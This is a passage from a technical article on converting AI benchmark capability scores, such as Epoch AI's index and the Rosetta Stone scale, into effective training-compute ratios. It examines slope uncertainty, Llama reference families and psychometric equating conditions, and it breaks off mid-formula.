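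Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, described in its *Methodology*, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. A model's published ECI is the average of its capability range, and the 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so scores on noisier benchmarks have less influence. The assumed noise shrinks towards the ends of the scale. For example, a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% has a standard deviation of 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9% because perfect scores would break the calculation. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

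A benchmark's slope determines how many index points a model must gain to move from a low score to a high one. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model at that level should score 50% on each. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model must gain about 35 points to rise from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same rise takes about 13 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the best models would rise from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI in about a year.

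According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In the formula, 10 points change the log-odds on a given benchmark by the same amount whatever the model's starting score. For ARC-AGI, the change is 2.1. This follows from the assumed S-curve and does not guarantee that equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in usefulness.

In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place among 198 models with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. For comparison, these are the scores and intervals that Epoch AI gives for four earlier record-holders:

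| Model | ECI | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

These intervals are about three to five points wide. If the intervals for the 2026 models are similarly wide, a one-point lead is weak evidence that the leading model is more capable.

The intervals describe each model's position relative to the two anchors, which have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixes them. A multiplier depends on the gap between two models, and the two published intervals are not enough to determine the uncertainty of that gap. If both models took the same benchmarks, an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty moves them in the same direction and partly cancels in the gap. An analyst can instead calculate the gap in each of the Bayesian fit's simulated solutions and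 measure the spread of the results.

A model's ECI can change even if nobody tests it again. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so a new model's results can alter the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which then shifts the ECI of every other model tested on it. New results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5 can rescale the whole index, because the scale is defined by fixing their scores at 130 and 150.

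The shifts are usually slight, but they affect multipliers. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 older scores to their data, GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5-high fell from 2.65 to 2.61, which shrank the gap between them from 1.05 to 0.99. If the original gap corresponded to an effective compute ratio of 100 and the compute slope stayed the same, the new gap would correspond to a ratio of 77. Analysts should take both models' scores from the same version of the index and record its date.

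### Averages instead of questions

Standard IRT works with individual questions, while the Rosetta Stone model and the ECI use one average score for each model on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose averages because they wanted to cover a broad range of tasks, and many benchmarks have no public question-level results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such results routinely.

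Using averages makes the weight of a set of questions depend on how they are grouped into benchmarks. If an analyst splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, each half counts as a full benchmark in the fit, so the same questions get twice the weight. Suppose a model has taken two benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope, and its scores correspond to a capability of 140 on the first and 150 on the second. The fit puts the model at about 145. After the first benchmark is split, two scores correspond to 140 and one to 150, so the estimate drops to about 143.

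The effect could be large with real benchmarks. MMLU covers 57 subjects but counts as one of the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone data. If each subject were entered as a separate benchmark, they would outnumber the other 37. The same split would not change a question-level fit, because the questions and answers would be the same.

The Bayesian version has the same weakness. It can give a noisy benchmark less weight, but it still treats the two halves as separate evidence, so splitting the benchmark would also narrow the credible intervals without adding information. Two benchmarks with different names that test nearly the same thing have a similar effect. Question-level models have a related problem because they assume that answers to different questions are independent once ability is taken into account. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls this assumption local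 independence.

Researchers have used question-level data where they exist, as Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues did in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Such data also need checking. In the public SWE-bench Verified files, Bulut found a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6%, but its task-by-task record marked every task as unresolved.

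### Few test-takers and many relatives

Moving to individual questions would not solve every problem, because statisticians developed the estimation methods for human exams, such as school exams that may have a few dozen questions and many thousands of candidates. An AI benchmark can have thousands of questions but published results for only a few dozen models.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026). They generated artificial answers using realistic question parameters and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They then checked how well four estimation tools recovered those values across three IRT models and 18,000 simulated conditions.

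The study found problems with both older and newer tools. Classical methods can require too much computation on large benchmarks. Methods that can handle large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there are few models or when the models' capabilities are not normally distributed. Non-normal distributions are common in AI, where capabilities may be skewed or clustered. Bulut reports that the tools in the study recovered question parameters poorly with 30 test-takers.

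Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether they can recover the values they put in. Bulut did this with 160 artificial leaderboards, each containing a few dozen runs, and got a more encouraging result. The estimated task difficulties correlated at .96 with the true ones. This was an easier test, since Bulut's model has no discrimination parameters to estimate and the simulated data followed the model's own assumptions.

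These results do not apply directly to the Rosetta Stone model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from an average of only 35 AI models, close to the number that caused problems in the simulations. But each of its data points is an average over many questions, which is much less noisy than a single right or wrong answer. A simulation of the kind that Jiang and colleagues recommend, with the same missing data and the same clusters of AI models, would show how accurately the fit recovers differences in capability.

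Counting models also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because many models are closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 open models from a public leaderboard and found only 869 distinct sets of trained parameters, which came from 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper argues that this redundancy does not harm its estimates of question difficulty, because two random groups of 500 models gave estimates that correlated at .992. However, both groups probably contained relatives of the same models, so the agreement shows that the estimates are stable for that population but is weaker evidence about models from other families.

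Related models distort the fit more when there are fewer models and each has been run on only some of the benchmarks. If most of the models run on a benchmark come from one developer and share a weakness on it, the fit will make the benchmark look harder than it is. It will then overestimate the capability of a model from another developer that does well on that benchmark. The ECI includes several related models, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Its formula treats their deviations from the expected scores as independent, so its credible intervals are probably too narrow.

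## Converting capability points into compute

On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-5-high is 1.05 units more capable than GPT-4. Converting that gap into compute requires a slope, which is how much capability rises with training compute. Ho and colleagues estimated slopes from three families of Meta's Llama models. The gap corresponds to 190 times the compute with one family's slope and 6,300 times with another's.

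### From a gap to a ratio

Within a single training recipe, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. The constant b describes the quality of the recipe, since a higher b means more capability from the same compute.

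Solving for F gives the compute that a reference recipe needs to reach any capability:

F = exp((C − b) / k)

Dividing the result for model B by the result for model A cancels b and leaves

effective compute ratio = exp(ΔC / k)

where ΔC is B's capability minus A's. This is the single-benchmark formula again, with capability in place of log-odds and e in place of 10. It does not require the actual training compute of either model, so analysts can apply it to models whose developers keep that figure secret.

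Splitting the ratio into its two parts does require the actual compute. Writing the first equation for each model and subtracting gives ΔC = k ln(F_B / F_A) + Δb, where Δb is the difference between the two recipes' constants. Dividing by k and taking exponentials gives

exp(ΔC / k) = (F_B / F_A) × exp(Δb / k)

The left side is the effective compute ratio, F_B / F_A is the ratio of actual compute, and exp(Δb / k) is the efficiency multiplier. The split assumes that both recipes have the same slope.

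### Three Llama families

Ho and colleagues had four models from each family, which gave these results:

| Reference family | Slope k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (the original) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |

The average slope is 0.168. At that slope, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, and doubling the compute adds 0.12.

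To get the yearly gains, the group calculated b for every model with a compute estimate and fitted a trend through the models at the frontier of capability. With the average slope of k = 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. With a lower slope, compute accounts for less of the improvement, so b appears to rise faster, and dividing that rise by a smaller k increases the factor further.

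Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope and do not know why it is so low. Distillation could explain this, because a small model trained on a larger model's outputs tends to score better than its own training compute would suggest, which flattens the line. But as far as they know, Meta did not distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models, so they had no strong reason to exclude the family.

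Their main analysis excludes models known to be distilled, because the compute of the final training run doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. The exclusion is imperfect because companies often don't disclose distillation. The group notes that even a leading model such as o3 may be partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Including the distilled models also let them use Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which has a slope of 0.15. The average slope barely changed, to 0.1625, and the yearly gain was about 5 times.

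Another option is to fit one line through every model with a compute estimate, regardless of family. This uses far more data and gives a slope of 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24. Ho and colleagues expect this slope to be too high. Newer models tend to have more compute and better methods, so the slope of a single line includes the effect of better methods as well as compute.

Adding release date to the regression gives a yearly efficiency gain of about 20 times and a yearly rise in b of 0.37, which together imply a slope near 0.12. But compute and methods have improved so closely together that the regression can barely separate their effects. This problem largely disappears within a model family, so the Llama slopes are the better guide, even though they come from only twelve models.

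### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Ho and colleagues published capabilities and slopes, but not the compute ratios between particular models. Putting their values into exp(ΔC / k) gives these results:

| Comparison | Capability gap | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 to GPT-5-high | 0.14 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.49 | 12 | 18 | 59 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5-high | 0.56 | 16 | 28 | 106 |
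| GPT-4 to GPT-5-high | 1.05 | 190 | 520 | 6,300 |

Even rounding the slope to 0.12 matters for the largest gap. The unrounded slope could be anywhere from 0.115 to 0.125, which changes the ratio from about 9,200 to about 4,400.

The larger ratios also depend on extrapolating far beyond the fitted data. Epoch AI estimates from hardware and training time that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying that by 520 gives a hypothetical training run of 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest Llama 3.1 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the most of any model used to fit the line, so the calculation assumes the line stays straight up to nearly 300 times that much compute. GPT-5-high is much more capable than the Llama models, and the three families provide no data on how the curve behaves at that level.

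The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 can be compared with the actual increase in compute. The hardware-based range for GPT-4.5, 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 6 to 27 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. With the average slope, this gives an efficiency multiplier between 0.7 and 3.2, so extra compute could account for the whole improvement. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow reached a similar conclusion by extrapolating from the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend for the improvement over GPT-4 expected from ten times the pre-training compute. A tenfold increase in compute would make the efficiency multiplier 1.8.

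Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores are unsuitable for this division. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, apparently inferred from its benchmark scores. Dividing by that figure would give an efficiency multiplier of 6, but the argument would be circular, because the scores would determine both the effective compute and the estimate of actual compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, warns users to exclude such figures when they study how benchmarks relate to compute.

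According to Epoch AI, capability rose between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 while training compute very likely fell. The efficiency multiplier is therefore larger than the effective compute ratio of 28, though how much larger is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, and Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4. If training cost is roughly proportional to compute, GPT-5 used perhaps a quarter as much compute as GPT-4.5, and the multiplier is about 110. The other slopes in the table give 66 or 425.

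Epoch AI attributes the improvement mainly to post-training, the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into a finished product. Most language models used to receive about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Reasoning techniques then made extra post-training unusually productive, which produced the roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute. OpenAI applied these techniques to a smaller model because doing so at GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time and experiments.

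That saving would leave a factor of about 11 to explain. Compute used outside the final training run may explain some of it. Epoch AI points out that developers can use a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the larger model's training should count. The tenfold figure is also rough and varies by benchmark, so the remaining factor is weak evidence of any further advance.

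The comparison with Grok 4 is much less sensitive to the slope. GPT-5-high is only 0.14 units ahead and used about a fifth of the compute, which gives an efficiency multiplier between 10 and 16 across the slopes in the table. This multiplier describes a difference between two companies' models rather than the speed of progress, so it would be a mistake to turn it into a yearly rate. The models came out about a month apart, and Ho and colleagues note that compounding even a fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

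### How errors spread

Taking logarithms of the conversion shows why the size of the gap matters so much:

ln(effective compute ratio) = ΔC / k

An error in k changes this logarithm in proportion. If the true slope is 10% below 0.168, the ratio from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5-high rises from 28 to 41, and the ratio from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high doubles from 520 to about 1,040. A given error in the slope therefore changes the ratio by a factor that grows exponentially with the capability gap.

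Overstating a capability gap by 0.1 units multiplies the estimated compute ratio by 1.8 at the average slope, whether the gap is large or small. This error matters most when the models are close in capability.

The same check is possible on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where 24 to 29 points correspond to one Rosetta Stone unit. The average Llama slope is then 9 to 11 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the 6-point gap between o1-mini and o1 corresponds to a compute ratio of about 3.4 to 4.5. But o1-mini's 90% interval is itself 5 points wide, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.8 to 3.5 in compute.

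Averaging can also bias the estimate. The three Llama slopes give ratios of 340, 190 and 6,300 for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high. Averaging the slopes first gives a ratio of 520, while averaging the ratios gives about 2,300, because the Llama 3.1 ratio is much larger than the other two. The range is more informative than either average.

An error in the compute estimate for model A or B changes the efficiency multiplier by the same factor but doesn't affect the effective compute ratio. Epoch AI's guide gives a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way for its most reliable compute records, 10 for less certain records, and 31 for speculative ones. It cites GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record.

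Noise in the compute figures used to fit the reference curve also biases the slope. Random errors spread the points sideways on the chart, and a line fitted through a wider cloud is flatter. In the standard textbook case,

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true log compute across the models and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose that V is 9, so that a typical model is about a factor of 20 above or below the middle of the sample, and the true slope is 0.168. Compute records with a 90% interval of a factor of 10 would lower the fitted slope to 0.138. The ratio from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high would rise from 520 to about 2,000. With an interval of a factor of 3, it would rise to about 700.

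This bias should be small for the Llama families, because Meta published their parameter and token counts. If the 6ND rule overstates compute by the same percentage for every model in a family, the slope does not change. Regressions across many developers are more prone to the bias. Including release date makes it worse, because the slope then depends on differences in compute among models of similar age, and compute varies less among those models. This may partly explain why Ho and colleagues' regression, which includes release date, implies such a low slope.

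Analysts can carry the uncertainty through the whole calculation instead of adding it at the end. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which adjusts AI service prices for model quality, estimates capability scores from benchmarks and finds that their measurement error varies widely across models. It recalculates its price index for each of many plausible sets of scores, then combines the results using Rubin's rules, a standard statistical procedure. The same approach would suit a compute multiplier, with analysts also drawing a new value for the slope each time.

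Comparing models of equal capability also avoids the slope. Ho and colleagues grouped models into capability bands 0.3 units wide and tracked how the least compute needed to enter each band fell over time. Their estimates of the annual reduction ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider this method quite unreliable because each band holds so few models. The bands are also wide, each spanning a sixfold difference in compute at the average slope.

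Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-curve of score against compute, using models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It then hid the compute of one model at a time, read an estimate off each curve and took the median. The estimates missed the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method estimated 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

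That last miss could equally be a measurement of efficiency, since a model that scores as if it had used 4.6 times its actual compute has an efficiency multiplier of 4.6 relative to the fitted curve. The test cannot distinguish an efficient training recipe from a bad estimate, so the factor of 2.2 includes the effects of both. This suggests some caution about efficiency multipliers of 2 or 3 between individual models, which are no larger than the typical scatter.

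### Principal components and equivalent compute

The Rosetta Stone scale is one way to summarise benchmark scores before converting them to compute. Another is principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted combinations of them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to the scores of 77 base models (models before post-training) from 21 families on eight benchmarks.

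The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the top three explained about 97%. The first is close to a general average, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9.

The conversion to compute starts with a target task. Ruan and colleagues find the weighted sum of components, P, that best predicts performance on that task. They then fit a line through the reference family, P = w ln F + b, and solve it for compute:

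ln(equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w

The result is the compute that the reference family would need to match a given model. With Llama 2 as the reference, a model's capability is measured in "Llama-2 FLOPs". Dividing model B's equivalent compute by model A's gives exp((P_B − P_A) / w), the same form as before.

Unlike capability in the Rosetta Stone method, P depends on the target. When the target is performance on agent tasks, where a model takes many actions in sequence, P weights programming heavily. A model trained mostly on code can therefore have a large equivalent compute for agent tasks and a much smaller one for common-sense reading. The Rosetta Stone method would give that model a single capability and a single ratio.

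Ruan and colleagues tested their predictions more thoroughly than most researchers in this area. For several tasks, they fitted the relationship on 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The components predicted those scores much more accurately than training compute did. They also published predictions in May 2024 for models that did not yet exist. Four months later, they checked 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well.

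These tests support predicting one set of scores from another, but they do not validate the equivalent compute values, because converting to equivalent compute only relabels the horizontal axis. A reference family with half the slope would square every compute ratio between two models without changing any predicted score. The reference line also has very few points, since the study includes only three sizes of Llama 2.

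### A separate line for every recipe

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) build compute into a question-level IRT model in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. They observed that a model's ability rises linearly with the logarithm of its training compute, and fit that line separately for each recipe. The model's ability determines its probability of answering each question correctly, and the average of these probabilities over all the questions in a benchmark is its expected score.

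Truong and colleagues use the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option, which contains more information than a right-or-wrong answer. In simulations with the one-parameter model, this version recovered question difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, while the standard version needed at least 64. That would help with the shortage of test-takers in AI evaluation, but many commercial developers do not release these probabilities.

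The main experiment used models trained on 25 different mixtures of data, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Counting snapshots saved during training, the group had 6,612 versions and their results on 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They used the models from five mixtures to estimate how difficult the questions were. For the other 20 mixtures, they measured ability with only 50 questions per benchmark and extrapolated from small models to the largest size. They then counted how often the method correctly predicted which of two mixtures would score higher.

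The method matched the best conventional approach on three benchmarks, including MMLU, and was more reliable on four others. That conventional approach predicts loss from compute, then uses loss to predict benchmark scores. The method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty to separate the models.

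Ranking recipes correctly is easier than measuring the compute factor between them, and the study does not report such factors. But they could be calculated from its lines, which would give 20 or more reference families instead of three. The models are tiny by current standards. The approach also needs earlier results to establish how hard the questions are, and their difficulty may change under different test conditions.

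### The best score that a budget can buy

The methods so far describe the typical model trained with a given recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* instead estimates the score that the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pre-training compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used about 5,000 existing models and evaluated some 2,000 more, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve meant to have 98% of models on or below it. The fitting procedure penalises a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data without letting a single outlier determine it.

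At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated attainable score is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5. Reading a curve of attainable score against compute in reverse gives the compute at which good current practice reaches a given score. The ratio of the compute needed for two scores then reflects the best recipes available, whereas the Llama slopes reflect one developer's recipe.

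The researchers fitted the curves on one period and tested them on the next, using leaderboard models up to March 2025. On average, the share of new models below the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped modestly.

On four of the six benchmarks, the curve barely changed from one period to the next, staying within 2 points of the target share. Taken at face value, this result means the best open models needed about as much compute for a given score at the end as at the start, an efficiency multiplier near 1. Mertens and colleagues likewise found no shared progress on MMLU-Pro after mid-2024. On MATH Level 5, the curve moved up, so the compute needed for a given score fell.

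This is hard to reconcile with a sixfold yearly gain, but the two estimates concern different models. Ho and colleagues tracked the most capable models, many of them proprietary, while the leaderboard contains open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The 2-point margin is also generous, because if 96% of new models fall below a curve meant to cover 98%, twice the intended share lie above it. A few much more efficient training recipes could fit within that margin.

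## What psychometrics requires before scores can be converted

Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, have been converting scores for about a century. In the First World War, the US Army produced several forms of its Army Alpha intelligence test to prevent cheating, and a given score had to mean the same thing on each form. The theory that grew out of such problems sets conditions that a conversion must meet before anyone can treat the results as interchangeable. Converting capability to compute fails most of these conditions, although some failures matter much more than others.

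### Equating, weaker links and prediction

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) classifies score conversions by how the converted scores can be used. Equating, the strictest kind, applies to two forms of one test written to the same specification, and corrects for accidental differences in difficulty. If form X is slightly easier than form Y, a score of 28 on X might become 27.6 on Y. After equating, scores from the two forms can be used for the same purposes.

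Weaker links connect tests that differ by design. A concordance matches scores on tests with similar uses, such as the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. A vertical scale connects tests of increasing difficulty for successive school years. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of its report *Uncommon Measures*, classifies vertical scales as a form of calibration, which puts tests with different specifications on one scale. Calibrated scores are comparable, but the National Academies' *Coming to Terms* warns against expecting the same results in different populations. The Epoch Capabilities Index resembles a vertical scale because it links easy benchmarks to hard ones that were run mostly on different models.

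Prediction has another goal, which is the best guess of a person's score on one test given their score on another. The difference shows in the formulas. Aligning two scales means matching their means and standard deviations:

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X) × (x − μ_X)

Predicting adds the correlation r between the tests:

y = μ_Y + r × (σ_Y / σ_X) × (x − μ_X)

Unlike a prediction, an alignment works equally well in both directions. Suppose both tests have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and they correlate at 0.8. Alignment converts a score of 700 on X into 700 on Y, and back into 700 on X. Prediction gives 660 on Y, because a very high score usually includes some luck. Predicting back from 660 gives 628 on X instead of the original 700.

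### Linking through shared questions

An IRT scale has no natural zero or unit, so two separate fits give numbers on different scales even when they describe the same ability. *IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 2025) discusses procedures for putting such fits on a common scale. Testers usually do this with anchor items, questions that appear in both tests.

In the one-parameter model, a single shared question, called an anchor, is enough in principle. *Linking and equating* (2014), a text on Rasch measurement, gives the arithmetic. If the anchor has difficulty d_A in the first fit and d_B in the second, adding d_A − d_B to every value in the second fit puts both fits on the same scale.

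When the units may differ too, the mean–sigma method finds the conversion θ₁ = Aθ₂ + B that gives the anchors the same mean and standard deviation in both fits:

A = σ₁ / σ₂ and B = μ₁ − Aμ₂

Here is an invented example with three anchors:

| Anchor question | Difficulty in fit 1 | Difficulty in fit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | −1.5 |
| Medium | 1 | −1.0 |
| Hard | 2 | −0.5 |

The means are 1 and −1, and the standard deviations are 0.82 and 0.41, so A is 2 and B is 3. A model with an ability of 0.5 in the second fit has an ability of 4 on the first scale.

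Suppose the hard question had leaked into the training data of the models in the second fit, lowering its estimated difficulty there from −0.5 to −0.8. A becomes 2.8, B becomes 4.1, and the same model's ability becomes 5.4. The gap between any two models from the second fit grows by 39%. If the correct gap corresponded to a compute ratio of 100, the inflated gap would correspond to about 590.

Testers guard against this by using many anchors. According to Moses, the traditional minimum is 20 questions or 20% of the test, and the anchors should resemble the test as a whole. Errors also build up when testers link each new form to the one before it. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's administrators linked new forms to four old ones, which made a faulty link easier to detect. Good links can be expensive. The Anchor Test Study of 1972 cost more than $1 million to link eight reading tests.

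Epoch AI avoids separate conversions by fitting all its data together, but an analyst who mixes versions of the index still has to convert between them. AI evaluators have an advantage over schools because they can give the same model both tests without fatigue affecting the scores. The model also doesn't learn from the first test if its developer leaves it unchanged.

### The five conditions

Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*, set five conditions for equating:

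1. Both tests measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying skill or trait.
2. Both tests are equally reliable, so chance affects their scores to the same degree.
3. The conversion is symmetric: converting from X to Y and back returns the original score.
4. The conversion is equitable: test-takers at every level of ability have no reason to prefer one test to the other.
5. The conversion is the same in every population.

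Moses adds a sixth requirement, that people take both tests under the same conditions, and describes the list as aspirational. Real exams rarely meet every requirement perfectly. We can apply the list here by treating the capability score as one test and the logarithm of training compute as the other.

The construct condition fails because compute is a resource developers use to produce capability. Mixing mathematics, coding and reading in one index is a smaller problem, because equating allows a complex dimension as long as both scores measure the same one (Dorans et al., 2014, *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*). But it is often unclear what an AI benchmark measures. A review of 445 language-model benchmarks, cited in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), found that about 22% came with no definition of what they measured.

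Compute figures and benchmark scores also differ in reliability. For Meta's Llama models, compute is the more reliable measure, because Meta published the details needed to calculate it, while benchmark scores vary with prompts and contain grading errors. For many commercial models, the compute figure is less certain than the scores. This failure is probably the least serious. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critique of the five conditions, notes that an earlier list by the psychometrician Frederic Lord omitted equal reliability, and considers the condition more a convenience than a requirement.

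Equity fails whenever training recipes differ in efficiency. Suppose one safety rule applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another applies to any model more capable than a reference recipe would produce with that much compute. Developers wouldn't care which rule they faced if the two measures were interchangeable, but a developer with an unusually efficient recipe would prefer the compute rule, because it could build a model above the capability limit while staying below the compute limit.

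### Running the regression the other way

Whether the conversion is symmetric depends on how the analyst fits and uses the reference curve. Regressing capability on log compute gives the slope k, and the effective compute ratio is exp(ΔC / k). An analyst could instead regress log compute on capability and read the ratio off that line. The exponent then shrinks by a factor of R², the share of variation that the line explains:

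reverse ratio = exp(R² × ΔC / k)

For the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high, the average Llama slope gives a ratio of 520. The reverse regression would give about 280 if R² were 0.9 and 23 if it were 0.5. Matching standard deviations, as in a symmetric alignment, would give about 380 with an R² of 0.9. The three methods therefore give different ratios from the same data unless the points lie exactly on a line.

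Each regression suits a different question. Effective compute is about what a recipe would achieve with more compute, so the analyst should predict capability from compute and then solve for compute. To guess the undisclosed compute of an existing model, the analyst should instead predict compute from capability. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a line relating the same two quantities.

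With one fitted curve for both directions, the ratio from B to A is the reciprocal of the ratio from A to B. But the scaling curves for A's and B's recipes may have different slopes. Scaling A's recipe up to B's level could take 100 times the compute, while scaling B's recipe down to A's level might reduce compute by only a factor of 20.

### Different families, different answers

Population invariance is the condition that matters most for compute multipliers. Even concordances between the SAT and the ACT do not meet it. Moses reports that they differ between men and women and between racial and ethnic groups, largely because mathematics made up half of the combined SAT score but only a quarter of the ACT score.

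Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed a root-mean-square difference to measure how much a score conversion depends on the group used to compute it. The analyst squares the difference between each group's own conversion and the overall conversion, averages the squares across groups and takes the square root. The full measure divides this result by the standard deviation of the scores.

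Reference families can serve as the groups. For the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high, the three Llama slopes give ratios of 340, 190 and 6,300, compared with 520 for the average slope. The base-10 logarithms of these ratios are 2.53, 2.28, 3.80 and 2.71. The root-mean-square difference of the first three from the fourth is 0.68, or a factor of about 4.8.

Testers often ignore differences smaller than half the unit in which they report scores, since rounding mostly hides them. Even if an analyst rounded compute ratios to the nearest power of ten, half a unit would be a factor of 3.2, and the results from the Llama families differ by more than that. For the much smaller gap from Grok 4 to GPT-5-high, the results differ by a factor of only 1.2, so the choice of family may not matter much when two models are close.

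An analyst can account for this failure by naming the reference family, since a multiplier without one implies an invariance that the data contradict. "Llama 2's recipe would need 190 times the compute" and "Llama 3.1's recipe would need 6,300 times the compute" could both be true. Ruan and colleagues named the family when they expressed capability in Llama-2 FLOPs.

The choice of models also affects the capability scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated question difficulties from a particular set of models, and they warn that future models will need a new calibration.

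### What kind of link this is

Converting a capability score into compute is a prediction that the analyst reads backwards, since the reference curve predicts capability from compute.

Correlation is a useful check on such a curve. Moses describes a rule for deciding when two tests are similar enough for a concordance. The rule uses the share of uncertainty that knowing one score removes from the other:

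reduction in uncertainty = 1 − √(1 − r²)

The reduction reaches 50% at a correlation of .866, the proposed minimum. Within model families, Ruan and colleagues found R² values above 0.9 between compute and their main capability component, which correspond to a reduction of at least 68%. Compute and capability are therefore related closely enough within a family to pass this test, although they are different constructs.

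That is weak evidence about models outside the family. According to Moses, predictions work best for test-takers similar to those who supplied the data, and can become unstable when applied to other groups or over time. Estimating a compute multiplier for a commercial model usually involves both, because it applies a curve from one developer's older models to another developer's newer one.

### Equal steps and equal amounts

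Another objection is that the capability scale may not be an interval scale. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. A ranking shows only the order. Item response theory (IRT) orders models reasonably well, but the distances between them depend on the curve the analyst assumes.

The one-parameter model shows why. Replace its ability θ with t = e^θ and its difficulty b with d = e^b. The probability of a correct answer becomes

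P = t / (t + d)

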